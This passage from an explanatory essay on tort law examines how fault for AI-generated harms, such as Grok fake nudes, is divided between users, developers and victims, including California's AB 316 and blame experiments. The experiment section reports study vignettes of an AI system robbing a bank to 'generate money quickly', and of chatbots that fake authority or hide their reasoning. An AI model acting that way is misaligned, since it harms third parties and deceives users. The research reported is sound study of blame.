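California's rule, which voters adopted in 1986, makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as lost wages and the cost of therapy, but only severally liable for non-economic ones, such as humiliation. The developer in the example pays all of the $20,000 in economic losses and a tenth of the $80,000 in non-economic losses. The rule favors xAI, because several of the Grok suits are in California and much of the harm they describe is humiliation and distress.

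Some states reallocate a share that nobody can collect. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that American statutes and model laws that do this nearly always divide the share in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. In the example, the developer would pay everything, since nobody else is left. If the jury had instead put 80% of the fault on the user and 10% each on the developer and the victim, the developer and the victim would split the missing $80,000 equally, so the developer would pay $50,000 and the victim would go without the other $50,000.

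A victim's own carelessness can cost her much more than that. Open Casebook's *Class 21* describes the old rule of contributory negligence as a complete bar to recovery, so a victim with 1% of the fault gets nothing from a careless defendant. A few states, including Virginia, have kept this rule. Most have replaced it with comparative negligence, under which she would lose only $1,000 of her $100,000. Posting a holiday photograph is not careless, so a developer's argument that a woman was at fault for posting her picture should fail under either rule.

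Victims generally fare better under European law. In England, wrongdoers who cause the same damage are normally each liable for all of it, and can then claim contribution from one another. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage.

### When the user acted deliberately

In the example so far, the user's 90% and the developer's 10% count as the same kind of fault. Some American courts refuse to compare the fault of two parties when one acted deliberately and the other was only careless.

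Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), someone who is liable for failing to protect a person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must also cover the intentional wrongdoer's share. If the developer in the example owed the victim a duty of protection, it would then pay $100,000, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability.

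Indiana Office of Court Services' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013) describes how states differ on whether a careless party can reduce its liability by pointing to a deliberate wrong that its carelessness made foreseeable. Courts in Florida, Tennessee and Kansas do not allow this. Their reasoning resembles the limit on the intervening-act principle, which also stops a defendant from relying on conduct it should have guarded against.

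Indiana's Supreme Court took the opposite view in that case, as courts in Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota had done. It held that a jury could assign fault to a criminal when deciding what a careless property owner owed, because the state's statute defines fault to include intentional acts. Indiana also gives defendants no right of contribution, so an owner who had to pay the criminal's share could not have recovered it from the criminal. In such a state, the developer in the example pays $10,000.

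The split need not be 90/10. The Indiana court noted that it had upheld a verdict giving a careless owner more of the fault than the attacker, because the attacker might never have had the opportunity to commit the crime without the owner's failure. A lawyer could make a similar argument about an image tool that turned a user's passing bad idea into a picture within seconds.

A Nebraska murder case shows how dividing fault can reduce what a negligent party owes. Brandon Teena, a young transgender man, told the county sheriff that two men had raped him. The sheriff did not arrest them, and within a week they murdered Teena. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) recounts that the trial court found the county negligent but assigned 85% of an $80,000 award for non-economic losses to the murderers. Even with some economic damages added, the county owed only $17,360.97. The state's Supreme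 Court reversed this division because Nebraska law did not allow courts to apportion damages between negligent and intentional wrongdoers.

Bublick argues that dividing fault in such cases can "effectively repeal" the duty to protect, because the deliberate wrongdoer will nearly always bear most of the fault. This is a good objection, since it means that the worse the crime a defendant should have prevented, the less it pays for failing to prevent it. Utah's highest court held in *Graves v. North Eastern Services* that juries must include intentional wrongs when they apportion fault. According to Attorney at Law Magazine's *An Answer to the Intentional Tortfeasor Question*, the majority conceded that this might "dampen incentives" to prevent misconduct, but trusted juries to divide fault sensibly and considered itself bound by the statute.

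Dividing fault can also reduce what the abuser owes. Under pure several liability, if a jury assigns the developer 10% of the fault for a $100,000 loss because the tool was badly made, the user owes $90,000 instead of the full amount. *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) held that intentional wrongdoers in California cannot use the state's mixed rule to reduce what they owe for non-economic losses.

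### California's AB 316

If a jury also assigned a percentage of the fault to the AI, the victim could lose that part of her damages, because a model has no money and nobody can sue it. A California law, AB 316, makes it harder for a defendant to shift responsibility this way.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section covers users as well as developers, so a man whose victim sues him over an AI-generated fake nude can't use that defence either.

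The section expressly allows defendants to present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A developer can therefore still argue that the user was mostly at fault, that its model did not cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

The fault-shifting part of that list addresses an industry objection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports that in June 2025, before the bill contained these exceptions, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would exclude such evidence. Amendments of 2 September clarified which defences and evidence remained available (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). A week later the Assembly approved the amended bill by 78 votes to none (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).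 It took effect on 1 January 2026.

The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the banned defence. It cited an attempt in Canada, where Air Canada told a tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars for the chatbot's wrong advice on fares.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and it has little reach in the Grok cases. It creates no new claim, and plaintiffs still have to prove every element of existing claims. xAI has mostly blamed its users and described Grok as a neutral tool under their control, which is nearly the opposite of the banned defence that the AI acted on its own. The law could matter more where a tool adds nudity that nobody requested. Even then, a developer may say that it could not have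 foreseen the result, and a court will have to decide whether that is a permitted argument about foreseeability or the banned defence in other words.

### Experiments on blame

Of the experiments on how ordinary people divide blame, the one in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) most closely matches the case of a malicious user and a careless developer. British and American participants read about a user who told an AI system to break into bank accounts. The developer had learned in testing that the system could help attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. The 81 participants whose answers counted rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

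The user's average rating was 87.5, the developer's 77.8 and the AI system's 49.2. These total well over 100, as the separate-duties view would predict, though rating each party on a separate scale also made that possible. The gap between user and developer was fairly small (a standardised difference of 0.33, where researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium).

In another version, 78 participants read about a user who innocently asked the system to "generate money quickly" and left it unsupervised. The system, which the developer had not tested properly, then chose to rob a bank. The user averaged 36.4, the AI system 68.5 and the developer 82.2.

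Carro and Lagnado also ran both stories without mentioning the developer. The innocent user's blame was then 49.7, so mentioning a careless developer seems to have reduced it by about 13 points, a drop that only just reached statistical significance. The malicious user's blame was about 87 either way, so people apparently let a careless developer partly excuse the innocent user but not the malicious one. No version had a careful developer, so the experiment can't show how much the developer's rating depended on its carelessness.

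Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four fictional cases and to divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and, at first, the AI itself. In one case, a fan had made fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, and a scammer used one to trick her husband out of $100,000.

About 36% of the participants whose answers passed a check blamed the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%, and moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another started from the same figures but raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

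In 71 of the 97 sets of answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user, although all of it could have gone to the company. Much of this was rescaling of the other shares, but in 26 of 95 sets (27%) the victim or the user took on more than rescaling would explain. Any amount shifted to the victim reduces her compensation by the same amount.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless companies and careless users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, which would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. They also looked for signs that jurors would find a company at fault just to make it pay. Findings that would make the company pay rose by only 0.6 percentage points when participants were told about joint and several liability, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5, so a modest effect remains possible.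 The cases involved only unintentional wrongs, and the participants had university degrees and did not deliberate, so a real jury facing a malicious user might behave quite differently.

People put little blame on users who didn't ask for the harm. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a small study of manipulative chatbots, 22 participants held the company responsible for a chatbot that faked authority, 8 the model and 2 the user. For a chatbot that hid its reasoning, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user.

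People who use AI also seem to get less credit for good results while still being blamed for bad ones. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who published a blog post after skimming it. The post was either useful or full of harmful disinformation, and Robin had written it without AI, with an ordinary language model, or with one trained on Robin's own writing.

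| Effect of using an ordinary model instead of writing by hand | Credit for a useful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Down 18.5 points (effect size 0.74) | Up 11.4 points (0.67) |
| United States | Down 24.7 points (0.96) | No significant change |
| China | Down 11.8 points (0.59) | No significant change |

In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with handwriting. Training the model on Robin's own work restored most of the lost credit in Britain and the United States. The results show that people don't accept "the AI wrote it" as an excuse, but not whether they would also blame the developer, because nobody rated the company that made the model.

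These experiments describe people's intuitions, which can be unfair. A juror who moves the AI's share of the blame to the victim does so without new evidence against her. The answers also depend on how researchers ask. People can blame everyone heavily when they rate each party on a separate scale, but when the shares must add up to a fixed total, blaming one party more means blaming another less. Lawyers have good reason to study these habits because juries set real percentages. But if most people gave the developer 10% of the blame, that would not prove that it deserved 10%, or that the victim should go without the other $90,000.

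### Whether to make the developer pay

There are good practical reasons to pursue developers. One change to a filter affects every user, while users have to be sued one at a time. Many users are anonymous or have no money, whereas a company can insure itself and spread the cost over its customers.

The developer's share of the loss also affects whether it takes precautions. If a $30,000 filter would prevent a $100,000 loss, leaving it out is careless by Learned Hand's formula. But a developer that expects to pay only 10% of the loss saves $20,000 by leaving the filter out, while one that expects to pay the whole loss saves $70,000 by installing it.

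Joint liability could also push developers to refuse more lawful requests, because a developer that falls just short of reasonable care can be made to pay all the damages. But a developer that takes reasonable care is not liable for negligence under either rule, which limits the problem. Clearer standards of care would limit it further.

Joint and several liability is a greater risk for small developers than for xAI. Ten judgments like the one in the example would cost a developer $100,000 under several liability and $1 million under joint and several liability, and the larger sum could easily put a small developer out of business. Someone who releases an open model may not know who used it, so the right to claim contribution from the user is nearly worthless. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the burden on small companies and believe that stronger incentives for safety justify it, but their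 experiment did not test that.

A court can consider a small developer's resources when deciding what care it owed, and a legislature could cap its liability or require insurance. But if a careless developer is fully protected and the user can't pay, the victim is left without the missing $90,000. It is hard to see why the victim, who did nothing wrong, should bear that loss instead of the developer.

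Making the developer liable might also lead users to behave worse, if they expect a company to pay for the harm. But the user can still owe as much as before, and the developer has a reason to seek contribution from him. Damages were never likely to deter a user with $500 in the bank, who has more reason to fear losing his account or being arrested.
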